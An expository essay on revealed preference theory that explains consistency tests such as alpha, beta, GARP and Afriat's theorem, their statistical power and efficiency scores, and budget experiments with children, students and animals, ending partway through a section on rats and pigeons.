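# Can consistency tests on choices show that an agent has a utility function before its values are inferred?

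## The question and the terms it needs

In revealed preference theory, economists infer an agent's preferences from its choices. They record what the agent picks from various sets of options and check the picks for consistency. If the picks pass, they describe the agent as maximizing a utility function, which assigns a number to each option so that the agent always picks an option with the highest number available. The agent is usually a shopper, but researchers have also run tests of this kind on children, starlings, hummingbirds, monkeys, worms and language models.

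Consistency tests matter outside economics because most methods for inferring an agent's values assume that the agent has a utility function. Inverse reinforcement learning, which computes from an agent's behaviour a reward that the agent could be pursuing, usually takes the existence of such a reward for granted. Economists who study biases often do something similar. According to the lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, even many "behavioral" models have people maximizing a fixed preference relation. If the assumption is false, the method may well return numbers anyway, and the numbers need not look odd. It would be useful to check the assumption before inferring a particular utility function, and a consistency test seems to offer such a check, since it examines whether any utility function could produce the agent's observed choices. How far this works depends on exactly what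 the test detects, and explaining that requires some definitions.

### Menus, choices and preferences

A menu is the set of options from which the agent chooses on one occasion. An apple, a banana and a cherry make seven possible menus, but only the three pairs and the full set give the agent anything to decide. A record of choices lists what the agent chose from each menu, which can be more than one option because the theory allows ties.

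A preference is a comparison between two options. Border (2012), in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, remarks that "I prefer to ride my motorcycle" means nothing to an economist until the speaker says what he prefers it to. Economists usually require preferences to have two properties. Completeness means that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

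Transitivity is the more contentious of the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker who cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups is indifferent between them, yet clearly prefers the first cup to the last. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump, in which a collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A pays ten cents for each swap and will keep trading in the same circle forever. A utility function requires transitivity for a simpler reason, which is that no assignment of numbers can put A above B, B above C and C above A.

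Revealed preference is the idea that an agent's choices show its preferences. If the agent chose the apple when the banana was also on the menu, the observer infers that the agent ranks the apple at least as high as the banana. Border acknowledges that adopting this principle puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks that people have no preference relation, or that they have one and don't choose by it.

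Last, a utility function rationalizes a record of choices if maximizing the function would produce those choices. Suppose the agent takes the apple from every menu that has one, and the banana from the menu of banana and cherry. Then a utility function that assigns 3 to the apple, 2 to the banana and 1 to the cherry rationalizes the record.

### Alpha and beta

Two conditions on the record settle whether such numbers exist. Write C(M) for what the agent chooses from menu M.

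Alpha requires that if x is in C(A), and B is a smaller menu that still contains x, then x is in C(B). An agent who takes the apple from all three fruits must still take it when the cherry is gone. Alpha is one form of the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the idea that the preference between two options does not depend on what else is on the menu. The economist Amartya Sen gave the condition its letter, but Border traces the condition itself to John Nash, who used it under the name IIA in his work on bargaining, and to Herman Chernoff, who proposed it for statistical decisions.

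Beta requires that if x and y are both in C(A), and B is a larger menu that contains all of A, then y can be in C(B) only if x is too. An agent who is equally happy with the apple or the banana violates beta if, once a cherry is added to the menu, it accepts the banana but not the apple. If the agent chooses exactly one option from every menu, there are no ties, so beta holds automatically and only alpha needs to be tested.

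If there are finitely many options and the record covers every menu, a utility function rationalizes the record if and only if alpha and beta both hold. *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (Schenone, 2024) credits Kenneth Arrow (1959) and Sen (1971) with a version of this theorem that replaces alpha and beta with a single condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference.

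Choices that maximize a utility function satisfy both alpha and beta. An option with the highest number on a large menu still has the highest number on any smaller menu that includes it, which gives alpha, and options that tie have equal numbers wherever they appear, which gives beta. For the converse, Dean's *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization* builds a ranking from choices between pairs. In this ranking, x is at least as high as y if the agent chooses x from the menu of x and y. The ranking is complete because the agent always chooses something. To show that it is also transitive, we can take an agent that chooses the apple over the banana and the banana over the cherry (ties allowed), but does not choose the apple from the apple and the cherry, and check what it could choose from all three.

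- If it chose the apple, alpha would require the apple from apple and cherry as well, and the agent did not choose it there.
- If it chose the banana, then by alpha it would also choose the banana from apple and banana. It chooses the apple there too, so the two tie, and beta puts the apple among the choices from all three. The case above has just excluded that.
- If it chose the cherry, the same reasoning makes the cherry tie with the banana and puts the banana among the choices from all three, which is also excluded.

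Nothing is left to choose, so the supposition was wrong and the ranking is transitive. Dean then shows that choosing the top of this ranking reproduces the whole record, and assigns numbers to the options one at a time. A new option that ties with an earlier one gets the same number. If it beats all the earlier options, it gets the highest number so far plus one, and if it loses to all of them, it gets the lowest minus one. Otherwise, it gets the number halfway between those of its nearest neighbours.

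### How a record can fail

The table shows three agents. A utility function rationalizes the choices of the first and of neither of the others.

| Menu | Steady agent | Menu-dependent agent | Circular agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple, banana | apple | banana | apple |
| banana, cherry | banana | banana | banana |
| apple, cherry | apple | apple | cherry |
| apple, banana, cherry | apple | apple | no observation |

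The menu-dependent agent breaks alpha because it takes the apple from all three fruits but the banana when the cherry is removed. Its choices from pairs are still transitive, ranking the banana above the apple and the apple above the cherry, so it would pass a test that offered only pairs. Schenone gives an example with four fruits in which dates lose to every other fruit in pairs, yet the agent is willing to take dates from the full menu.

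No numbers fit the circular agent's choices, but Dean points out that the record doesn't violate alpha or beta, because it includes no larger menu to compare the pairs with. Had the experimenter offered all three fruits, any answer would have broken one of the conditions. The theorem avoids this problem by requiring choices from every menu, but ten options have 1,023 non-empty menus and twenty have more than a million. Border notes that all pairs and triples are enough, which reduces the total for ten options to 165, but even that is a lot to expect outside a laboratory. For incomplete records, economists use a stronger condition, the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which rules out circles of any length.

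Ties are also a problem, because agents rarely reveal that they would have been just as happy with another option. Dean shows that a test is useless if it requires only that the chosen option be *among* the agent's best, since every possible record passes when all the options are given the same utility. A usable test needs some evidence that the agent strictly prefers one option to another. Even an announced tie is ambiguous, since the agent may be indifferent or may be unable to compare the two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Preferences* describes a way to tell the difference, which is to improve one option slightly. An indifferent agent should then choose the improved option, while an agent that cannot compare the two will still accept either. On this view, preferences appear complete partly because the agent is made to choose.

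### Other conditions called independence

Alpha is easy to confuse with two conditions that have similar names. One is the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which concerns gambles. If the agent prefers an apple to a banana, the axiom requires it to prefer a coin toss between an apple and a cherry to a coin toss between a banana and a cherry. An agent can violate this and still have a complete and transitive ranking of gambles and always choose the one it ranks highest. But its preferences can't be represented by the kind of utility function in which the value of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of the values of its prizes. *Ordered Reference Dependent Choice* (Lim, 2019) makes the same distinction, treating the weak axiom as general rationality and independence as a postulate specific to risk.

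Arrow's theorem on voting includes a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, it requires the social comparison of two alternatives to depend only on how individuals rank those two. The condition applies to rules that combine many people's rankings into one, so one person's choices can neither satisfy nor violate it. Arrow also used alpha in his 1959 paper on choice, which has added to the confusion between the two conditions. For agents whose choices vary from one occasion to the next, there are also probabilistic forms of IIA, the constant-ratio rule and regularity, which concern how often the agent picks each option.

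### What the numbers mean

The steady agent's utilities were 3, 2 and 1, but 100,000, −1 and −2 would fit its choices equally well, as would 1, 0.9999 and 0.998. By Dean's uniqueness theorem, a second set of numbers rationalizes the same choices exactly when it puts the options in the same order. Utility of this kind is *ordinal*. We can test whether the agent ranks the apple above the banana, but not whether the apple is worth twice as much to it, because that is true under some of the utility functions that fit and false under others.

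In *cardinal* utility, the distances between the numbers are meaningful as well as their order. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, showed how to get these distances from choices between gambles. Roughly, the method is to find how large a chance of the cherry the agent will accept, in a gamble between the apple and the cherry, before it would rather have the banana for certain. Only the zero point and the unit remain arbitrary. The distances matter to anyone acting on the agent's behalf, because knowing that it ranks apple over banana over cherry does not settle whether to give it the banana or to gamble on the apple.

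Economists have changed their view of what utility is more than once. In the nineteenth century they largely took it to be pleasure, with preference following from it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vilfredo Pareto argued in 1909 that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that economists should settle for the order in which people rank options, which made preference the basic notion. John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen went further in 1934 and rejected cardinal utility, but they still thought of preferences as mental evaluations. In 1938 Samuelson complained that even this theory showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept", and proposed to define preference by choice alone. Under his weak axiom, a shopper who buys one batch of goods when a second is affordable does not, on another occasion, buy the second when the first is affordable. Arrow proposed in 1959 to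 simplify the theory by considering choices from all finite menus instead of only those that prices and incomes create, and Sen's alpha and beta belong to that setting. Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, warns against treating all this as one theory; he finds a broad framework with sharply different versions.

This history leaves two readings of utility. On the "as if" reading, a utility function is a compact description of choices, and the agent behaves as if it maximized these numbers, whatever goes on inside it. On the mental reading, the numbers represent the agent's evaluations, which cause its behavior. Most economists never followed Samuelson in excluding mental states, and philosophers still argue over which notion economics uses. The theorem is compatible with both readings because it only connects a set of choices with a set of numbers.

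### From choices to values

Getting from behaviour to values takes six steps, and the consistency test is only one of them.

1. **Describe the options.** Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa imagined a diner who orders chicken when the alternative is steak tartare, but switches to the steak tartare on learning that the kitchen also does frog legs. That breaks alpha. But frog legs are a sign of a good restaurant, and "steak tartare in a good restaurant" is arguably a different dish. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the agent's objectives or norms.

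2. **Record the choices.** Border has a burrito on Monday, pasta on Tuesday and sushi on Wednesday, all from the same cafeteria. This might be a three-way tie, or it might be a single choice of a varied week, from which almost nothing follows.

3. **Test the record,** with alpha and beta if it covers enough menus and with GARP if it does not.

4. **Conclude that a utility function exists.** The record is finite, and the conclusion usually takes in menus that the agent has never faced. Sen remarked in 1971 that an axiom which has survived some observations is, for the rest, "still an assumption rather than an established fact".

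5. **Find which utility function it is.** Ordinal data leave infinitely many, and an observer who wants magnitudes has to bring in gambles or further assumptions.

6. **Read the function as what the agent values.** Border describes someone with a great fear of odd numbers, who prefers $2 to $1,001 and $1,001 to $1. This person's choices are rational in the technical sense, and a utility function rationalizes them without difficulty. Whether it measures how much the person values money, or only how much they fear odd numbers, is something the choices leave open.

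## How choices under a budget are tested for consistency

Testing alpha and beta requires choices from more menus than most researchers can collect, so economists usually work with budgets instead. The agent gets a sum of money to spend on two or more goods at stated prices, and its menu is every bundle (combination of quantities) it can afford. Each purchase ranks the chosen bundle against all the other affordable ones, so ten or twenty purchases yield many comparisons.

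A consistency test needs budgets that overlap without one containing the other. With two goods, the bundles that use up the money lie on a straight line, and a change in relative prices tilts the line. If only the amount of money changes, the new line is parallel to the old one, and no two choices that spend everything can conflict, because an agent on the lower line could not have afforded anything on the higher one. The experimenter therefore changes the relative prices too, so that the lines cross. Harbaugh, Krause and Berry note in *GARP for Kids* that studies of household shopping tend to have little power to reject rational choice, because market prices vary little and the data usually lump goods into categories.

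Tastes may also change between purchases, which would look like inconsistency. To avoid this, several experimenters have presented all the budgets in one sitting, then drawn one at random and given the agent what it chose from that budget. This gives the agent a reason to take every choice seriously. But as Harbaugh and colleagues acknowledge, this method works only if preferences are independent of irrelevant alternatives, so that the choice from one budget doesn't depend on the other budgets presented.

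### Revealed preference at given prices

Suppose an agent has 8 coins to spend on each of two occasions. On the first, an apple costs 1 coin and an orange costs 2. On the second, the prices are swapped. The agent first buys 2 apples and 3 oranges, then 3 apples and 2 oranges. Each purchase costs all 8 coins, but the agent could have bought either bundle for 7 on the occasion when it chose the other.

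To say what is wrong with this, write x_t for the bundle bought on occasion t and p_t for the prices on that occasion, so that p_t·x_s is what bundle s would have cost at the prices of occasion t. The survey by Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, sets out the standard definitions:

- x_t is *directly revealed preferred* to x_s if p_t·x_s ≤ p_t·x_t. The agent could have afforded x_s and bought x_t.
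- It is *strictly* revealed preferred if p_t·x_s < p_t·x_t. The agent could have afforded x_s and had money left over.
- It is *indirectly* revealed preferred if a chain of direct comparisons leads from x_t to x_s, however many links the chain has.

The generalized axiom, GARP, forbids any cycle that contains a strict step. If the agent's choices rank x_t at least as high as x_s, directly or through a chain of comparisons, the agent must not buy x_s when x_t would have cost less. The fruit buyer violates GARP because each of its bundles is strictly revealed preferred to the other.

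The weak axiom (WARP) applies the same rule only to pairs of purchases, not to longer chains. The strong axiom, which Hendrik Houthakker introduced in 1950, covers chains of any length but rules out ties, because it treats the chosen bundle as strictly better than every other affordable bundle.

The assumption that more is better lets us infer strict preferences from choices under a budget. An agent that passes over a cheaper bundle could have bought it and spent the change on a little more of something. If the agent always prefers more, it must strictly prefer what it bought to the cheaper bundle. Without this assumption, any choices would pass the test, as they would in a test of menus with unlimited ties, because the agent could be indifferent between all the bundles.

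### Afriat's theorem

An agent that maximizes a utility function in which more is better cannot violate GARP, since going round a cycle would put a bundle's utility above itself. Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967. If the record satisfies GARP, some utility function of this kind rationalizes it, and one can find it by solving a set of inequalities. For every pair of occasions s and t,

u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t), with every λ_t positive.

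Here u_t is the utility of the bundle bought on occasion t, and λ_t is roughly the utility the agent would have gained from one more coin on that occasion. The last term is the extra cost of bundle s over bundle t at the prices of occasion t, converted into utility. So the utility of bundle s can exceed that of bundle t by at most this amount. If bundle s was cheaper, its utility must be lower by at least what the saved money is worth.

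For the fruit buyer the inequalities are u_2 ≤ u_1 − λ_1 and u_1 ≤ u_2 − λ_2. Since both λs are positive, each utility would have to be lower than the other, so there is no solution.

If the agent had instead bought 2 apples and 4 oranges on the second occasion, that bundle would have cost 10 at the first prices, more than the agent had, while the first bundle would still have cost 7 at the second prices. The inequalities become u_2 ≤ u_1 + 2λ_1 and u_1 ≤ u_2 − λ_2, which hold when u_1 = 0, u_2 = 1 and both λs equal 1. To get the utility of any other bundle, we compute the right-hand side of the inequality for each occasion and take the lowest result. For a apples and o oranges, this is the smaller of a + 2o − 8 and 2a + o − 7. The agent's two purchases have utilities of 0 and 1, and on each occasion no bundle it could afford has a higher utility than the one it bought.

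The inequalities are linear in the unknowns, so a computer can quickly check whether they have a solution, even for long records. A utility function built from a solution is continuous and concave (the utility of an average of two bundles is never less than the average of their utilities). If any utility function in which more is better fits the record, a continuous and concave one does too, so budget data of this kind can't refute continuity or concavity separately. Many utility functions usually fit the same purchases.

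### How often a random chooser passes

Passing a consistency test is weak evidence of preferences if most random choices would also pass. Suppose an agent with no preferences picks a point at random on each of the two fruit budgets, with every point equally likely. The lines cross at 2⅔ apples and 2⅔ oranges. To violate GARP, the agent must land on the part of the first line that lies below the second, where it buys fewer than 2⅔ of a possible 8 apples, and on the corresponding part of the second line. Each part is a third of its line, so the chance of landing on both is 1 in 9, and the agent would pass the test 8 times out of 9.

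Gary Becker introduced random shoppers of this kind in 1962 to argue that their average behaviour can look like textbook demand. Peck (2006) shows that if shoppers divide their money between two goods at random, their mean demand is that of a single shopper who maximizes a utility function and always spends a fixed share on each good. If choices are spread evenly along the budget line, as in Becker's model, each share is one half. Random fruit buyers would then average 4 apples and 2 oranges on the first occasion and 2 apples and 4 oranges on the second. Each average bundle costs 10 at the other occasion's prices, which is over the budget, so the averages satisfy GARP even though one buyer in nine violates it. Pooled data therefore cannot show that any individual is maximizing anything, so the test has to use each agent's own choices.

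Later researchers used the random shopper as a benchmark, a change that *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* traces through six experiments. According to *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022), Bronars (1987) examined how often a test would detect choices made uniformly at random, in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*. This rate is the usual measure of a test's power. To estimate it, researchers simulate thousands of random choosers on the budgets they plan to use and count how many violate GARP. For the two fruit budgets, the power is 1/9.

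More budgets make a random chooser much more likely to fail the test. Suppose the experimenter offers each fruit budget five times and the random chooser picks afresh every time. A violation then occurs if at least one choice on each line falls in the critical third, which happens about three times in four. With ten rounds of each budget, it happens about 97 times in 100. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) reports a similar effect for a test based on WARP. Random choices pass on a single pair of decisions 6 to 9 percent of the time, but on all the pairs together only 0.05 percent of the time.

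The power of the two-budget test also depends on the angle at which the budget lines cross. If the more expensive fruit cost three times as much as the cheaper one instead of twice, the power would fall from 1 in 9 to 1 in 16. If it cost only 10 percent more, the power would rise to nearly 1 in 4. But then the bundle the agent passed over would never be more than about 9 percent cheaper than the one it chose, so the test would mostly detect small mistakes.

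Researchers can also correct the results for power afterwards. Economist Reinhard Selten's measure of predictive success subtracts the share of random choosers who pass from the share of real agents who pass. If every fruit buyer passed, the score would be only 1/9. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen and colleagues (2023) used this measure and Bronars's for the 25 budgets they gave to language models and people.

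They also ran a bootstrap check, in which simulated agents draw from the choices that real participants made. This is a harder comparison, because people who choose badly rarely spread their choices evenly along a budget line. In Harbaugh and colleagues' experiment, which used 11 lists of bundles taken from crossing budget lines, these simulated agents avoided every violation only 2 percent of the time.

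A test with high power against random choice can still miss other kinds of inconsistency. Echenique (2021), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, describes an agent whose tastes change between two occasions, so that it spends almost everything on the second of three goods and then almost everything on the third. In one design, the third good is cheap on the first occasion and the second good is cheap on the second, so the agent buys each good when it is expensive and violates GARP badly. In another design, the first good is cheap on the second occasion instead, and the agent does not violate GARP. Swapping the labels of the goods turns one design into the other, so random choosers violate GARP equally often in both.

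### Scoring a violation

A single violation is enough to fail GARP, so economists usually report how serious the failure is. The most common score is Afriat's efficiency index, also called the critical cost efficiency index. To compute it, we count x_t as revealed preferred to x_s only if x_s would have cost at most a fraction e of what the agent spent on x_t. Lowering e removes comparisons, and the index is the highest e at which no violation remains (or the limit, if there is no highest). For the original fruit buyer, the budget of 8 has to shrink to 7, so the index is 7/8.

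Many papers would say that this agent wasted an eighth of its money. Echenique objects that "waste" implies a goal the agent could have reached for less money, and that this goal can't be the utility its choices maximize, because they don't maximize any. He prefers a more careful wording from Polisson and Quah. An index of 0.875 means, in essence, that under some utility function each purchase was at least as good as anything costing up to 87.5 percent of the money spent. Something that cost more than that, but no more than the agent spent, may have been better. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, see no difficulty in interpreting the index this way.

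Hal Varian suggested 0.95 as the lowest score that should count as close enough to consistent. He chose it for what he called "sentimental reasons", borrowing the number from statistical significance, and admitted that it had no real basis. No fixed cut-off can work, because the scores that random choices earn depend on the budgets. On the two fruit budgets, even the worst possible choices, buying only the more expensive fruit each time, score 0.5. A random chooser usually commits no violation and scores 1, and the average is about 0.98, which is above Varian's cut-off. In the design of Harbaugh and colleagues, uniformly random choosers average 0.648, and simulated choosers who draw from the participants' own choices average 0.749. A score of 0.9 is therefore good evidence of consistency in that experiment but no evidence of it on the fruit budgets.

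The index also gives little information about how often an agent is inconsistent, because each cycle breaks at its weakest link. Echenique imagines Alice and Bob, who both switch between the same two sets of tastes. Over ten purchases, Alice follows one set nine times and the other once, while Bob alternates, but both score 0.8.

The Houtman-Maks score handles this case better. It is the size of the largest subset of purchases that satisfies GARP. Alice scores nine out of ten because dropping one purchase makes her consistent, while Bob scores only five. But the score ignores the size of each violation, so an agent that misses a saving of a penny does as badly as one that misses a saving of half its budget.

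The money-pump index measures how much money a trader could extract from the agent. If the two sets of fruit prices kept recurring, a trader could buy each bundle when it costs 7 and sell it to the agent when the agent pays 8, making 2 coins on every 16 that the agent spends. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, adds that the index is positive exactly when GARP fails, although it can jump when a choice changes only slightly.

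The efficiency index lacks that guarantee and can equal 1 even when GARP fails. Suppose the fruit buyer had chosen the crossing point, 2⅔ of each fruit, on the second occasion. That bundle would have cost exactly 8 at the first prices, so the record would still contain a cycle, but any reduction in the first budget would break it. Andrews proves that this problem has probability zero if the experimenter draws prices at random from a continuous range and the agent spends its whole budget and considers each budget separately.

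Echenique advises reporting several scores side by side. Some of his objections also apply to the alternative scores, since he finds that an agent with less stable tastes can score better on Varian's index and the money-pump index.

### When more is not better

Every test above assumes the agent would always rather have more. A shopper who has had enough oranges, or who can't spend the leftover money, may violate GARP while still maximizing a utility function.

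Dziewulski and colleagues give an example with goods that come only in whole units. The agent has 3 coins. It buys one apple for 3 when an orange costs 2, and later one orange for 3 when an apple costs 2. This violates GARP as badly as the first fruit buyer did. But the agent may only care how many pieces of fruit it gets, and 3 coins buy one piece on either occasion, so it has nothing to gain from choosing the cheaper fruit. The violation would be real if the leftover coin could buy something else that the agent wants and that comes in any quantity. (The original fruit buyer has no such excuse, because its leftover coin would have bought another piece of fruit.)

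An experimenter may also want a stronger assumption than "more is better". Suppose a ticket that pays 1 coin on heads costs 2 coins, a ticket that pays 1 coin on tails costs 1, and the agent spends its 2 coins on the heads ticket. A single purchase can never violate GARP. But the agent could have spent the same money on two tails tickets, which would pay 2 coins on tails and are a better gamble if the coin is fair.

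Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2016), in *A Comprehensive Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, generalize Afriat's theorem so that the experimenter can specify which options count as objectively better. If a gamble counts as better when it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every payoff, choosing the heads ticket fails the test by itself. Their approach also covers choices that don't involve shopping. But stronger assumptions create more ways to fail, and a failure may mean that the agent doesn't share the experimenter's view of what is better.

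### Two goods or many

With two goods, GARP and WARP are equivalent, as Hugh Rose showed in 1958, so any record that violates GARP contains two purchases that directly contradict each other. With three goods, a record can violate GARP without containing such a pair, as in the following purchases, where the agent has 8 coins each time.

| Occasion | Price of apple, orange, pear | Bundle bought | Cost of bundle 1 | Cost of bundle 2 | Cost of bundle 3 |
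|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 apples, 2 pears | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 2 apples, 2 oranges | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2 oranges, 2 pears | 6 | 10 | 8 |

Bundle 1 is strictly revealed preferred to bundle 2, bundle 2 to bundle 3, and bundle 3 to bundle 1. No two purchases contradict each other, because in every pair the agent could afford the other bundle on only one of the two occasions. The record therefore satisfies WARP but violates GARP, because the revealed preferences are intransitive. With only two goods, a record that contains a cycle always includes two purchases that contradict each other. An agent that fails a two-good test may well have intransitive preferences, but a mistake or a change of mind would explain the contradiction just as well. Passing the test is no separate evidence of transitivity either, since the absence of contradictory pairs already rules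 out longer cycles.

Adding goods solves this problem but makes the test less powerful. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, prove that, for a fixed number of purchases and under mild conditions on prices, the share of possible choices that satisfy GARP approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. This happens because every cycle includes at least one bundle that the agent bought when prices were lower on average and could still have afforded when they were higher. Such a bundle must be weighted heavily towards goods that were relatively cheap when average prices were higher. Random choices between two goods are often weighted heavily towards one of them, but random choices among twenty goods hardly ever favour the relatively cheap ones that strongly, because they spread the money across many goods.

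The test loses much of its power at realistic numbers of goods and purchases. Crawford and Tian simulated budgets whose prices vary about as much as prices in a set of Denver grocery purchases. With 10 purchases, more than 90 percent of possible choices pass once there are 9 goods. With 20 purchases, this happens at 13 goods. Even with 50 purchases, 95 percent pass at 20 goods.

Careful design helps somewhat. With 20 goods, 60 percent of possible choices would pass under one well-known laboratory design with 25 budgets, compared with 99 percent under the grocery-style prices. Another design, in which each new budget line runs through the bundle the agent has just chosen, does worse than the grocery-style prices because a few extreme prices can shift the next budget so far in or out that it hardly crosses the others.

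Extra assumptions about the utility function make the test much more powerful. With 24 goods and 10 purchases, almost all possible choices pass. If the experimenter also assumes that the goods fall into six groups of four, and that preferences within a group don't depend on what the agent buys from the others, at most about 7 percent pass. An agent that fails this stricter test may still be maximizing a utility function that doesn't divide the goods that way. Experimenters have mostly used two goods, where the test has more power but cannot isolate a failure of transitivity.

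## Budget experiments with children, adults, monkeys and worms

Harbaugh and colleagues had schoolchildren in Eugene, Oregon, choose among bundles made up of small bags of potato chips and boxes of fruit juice. The participants were second graders, aged about 7, and sixth graders, aged about 11, with economics undergraduates for comparison. Each got a packet of 11 pages, one for each budget, and circled their favorite of the three to seven bundles on each page. Every bundle on a page used up the whole budget, so nobody had to do any arithmetic. The participants then went through the packet again and could change their choices. Finally, the experimenters drew one page and handed over the bundle circled on it.

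| Group | Participants | No violations of GARP | Average number of violations | Average efficiency index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second graders | 31 | 26% | 4.3 | 0.93 |
| Sixth graders | 42 | 62% | 2.1 | 0.96 |
| Undergraduates | 55 | 65% | 2.0 | 0.94 |
| Simulated agents drawing on the participants' choices | 10,000 | 2% | 8.3 | 0.75 |

Even the 7-year-olds were far more consistent than the simulated agents, and their average index suggests that most of their violations were small. Consistency improved between ages 7 and 11 but hardly at all after that. Harbaugh and colleagues warn against concluding that only a quarter of 7-year-olds can choose rationally, because the share that passes depends on the test. James Andreoni and John Miller had 142 students divide money between themselves and another person on eight budgets, and only 9 percent violated GARP. Reinhard Sippel gave 42 students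 ten budgets and a wider range of goods, and 24 violated GARP.

Harbaugh and colleagues had math test scores for 37 of the sixth graders. Those with higher scores committed slightly fewer violations, but the scores explained only about 1 percent of the variation and the effect was not statistically significant. Psychologists have found that between about ages 7 and 9, children learn to reason transitively (if Ted is older than Bill and Bill is older than Jim, then Ted is older than Jim). But a child who likes juice more than chips can choose consistently without reasoning about it.

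Harbaugh and colleagues first used economics graduate students and faculty as the adult comparison group. These participants knew the theory and admitted afterwards that they had mainly wanted to avoid embarrassing violations. Most of them took as much as possible of one good every time, which can never violate GARP. A child could also have passed by accident, because the pages always listed the bundles from most juice to least. A child who circled the top line of every page would have made the same choices as one who cared only about juice.

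### Gambles with three outcomes

Budget tests also work with gambles. In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) gave 168 students at two Californian universities 50 budgets each to spend on three kinds of ticket. Each kind paid one token in a different one of three equally likely states and nothing in the other two. The students clicked on a point in a three-dimensional picture of each budget, and one of their 50 choices, drawn at random, determined their pay.

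Only 27 students (16 percent) satisfied GARP exactly. This is a strict standard over 50 budgets, because one misplaced click can create a cycle. The median efficiency index was 0.968, and 63 percent of students scored above 0.95.

Dembo and colleagues then calculated two stricter scores on the same scale. The first measures how far the budgets must shrink before the choices fit a utility function that never favours a plainly worse gamble. A student who bought more of a more expensive ticket than of a cheaper one broke this rule, since all three tickets were equally likely to pay. The second measures how far the budgets must shrink before the choices fit expected utility, which adds the independence axiom. No student's choices met either standard exactly. The median was 0.898 for the first score and 0.874 for the second.

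Economists have mostly blamed the independence axiom for the failures of expected utility since Maurice Allais published his counterexamples in 1953. They usually respond by weakening independence while still assuming that people have complete and transitive preferences and avoid plainly worse gambles. That change would help little in this experiment. For 85 percent of the students, the drop from a perfect score to the first of the stricter scores was larger than the further drop to the expected utility score. The difference was statistically significant for nearly as many students when Dembo and colleagues repeated the comparison on random halves of each student's choices.

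These results don't show that the students obeyed independence, though. If a student carelessly clicks a little away from the intended point, the lost efficiency counts towards the first drop, before the independence axiom is tested. Some of the large departure from the basic assumptions may therefore be ordinary error.

Dembo and colleagues also checked whether the design could detect violations of independence. They simulated students who chose at random but always respected the rule about plainly worse gambles. About 20 percent of them scored above 0.9 for expected utility with three tickets, compared with more than 80 percent with two. Extra goods make GARP easier for a random chooser to satisfy, but here the third ticket made it easier to distinguish expected utility from less restrictive theories.

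### Incomplete or intransitive?

With a third good, experiments can also separate two ways of failing GARP, which *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) interprets as failures of different axioms. An agent that maximizes a complete preference always satisfies WARP, even if the preference is intransitive. So if two purchases directly contradict each other, no complete preference fits them, and perhaps the agent cannot rank the two bundles. If the purchases form a longer cycle but no two directly contradict each other, a complete preference fits them, but it must be intransitive.

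In the experiment with equally likely states, all 141 students who violated GARP also violated WARP. For all but four of the 168 students, removing the WARP violations required shrinking the budgets by the same amount as removing the GARP violations. Several theories of choice under risk, including one by Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, allow preferences to be complete but intransitive. Dembo and colleagues conclude that such theories cannot explain these students' choices, because the theories allow cycles but not the contradictory pairs of choices that violate WARP.

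It is less clear that the students' preferences were incomplete. That conclusion follows only if each student had one fixed preference and applied it without mistakes for 50 rounds. A student with complete and transitive preferences can also violate WARP by misclicking or by changing their attitude to risk halfway through. The third good rules out only intransitivity as a sufficient explanation.

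*Ever since Ellsberg* applies the same tests to an experiment that David Ahn and colleagues published in 2014. The 154 participants again had 50 budgets and three tickets, but they knew only that one state had a probability of one third and that the other two shared the remaining two thirds. This uncertainty did not make their choices noticeably less consistent. Twenty participants (13 percent) satisfied GARP exactly, and the efficiency scores were distributed much as they were when the students knew all the odds.

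Some participants departed from expected utility in an orderly way. One bought nearly equal numbers of the two tickets with unknown odds in almost every round, which made the payoff depend less on the undisclosed probabilities. This participant scored 0.943 on GARP but only 0.660 on expected utility. Of all participants, 29 percent scored above 0.9 for expected utility. The share rises to 50 percent if each participant is scored on whichever of two looser models fits better. One model gives extra weight to the worse or the better of the two uncertain payoffs, while the other treats the three states as equally likely without requiring expected utility. Each model fit better than the other for a little over 40 percent of participants. Anyone inferring values from these choices would therefore need to know which kind of utility function to fit to each person, and a GARP score doesn't provide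 that information.

### Rats, pigeons and the price of a lever press

Experimenters can give animals a budget of effort instead of money. John Kagel, Raymond Battalio and Leonard Green did this with rats and pigeons that pressed levers for food. The number of presses allowed was the animal's income, and the amount of food per press set the price. In a typical experiment, as Harbaugh and colleagues describe it, the animal had one budget for about two weeks, until its consumption stabilized. The experimenters then changed the relative prices and adjusted the income so that the animal could still just obtain its old bundle of goods. In these experiments, 87 percent of the rats and 81 percent of the pigeons consumed less of the good whose price had risen.

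This tests WARP with two budgets. An animal that responded by consuming more of the good that had become more expensive would violate WARP. It would have passed over the new bundle under the first budget, when that bundle cost less than the old one, and then chosen it under the second budget, when the old bundle was still available.

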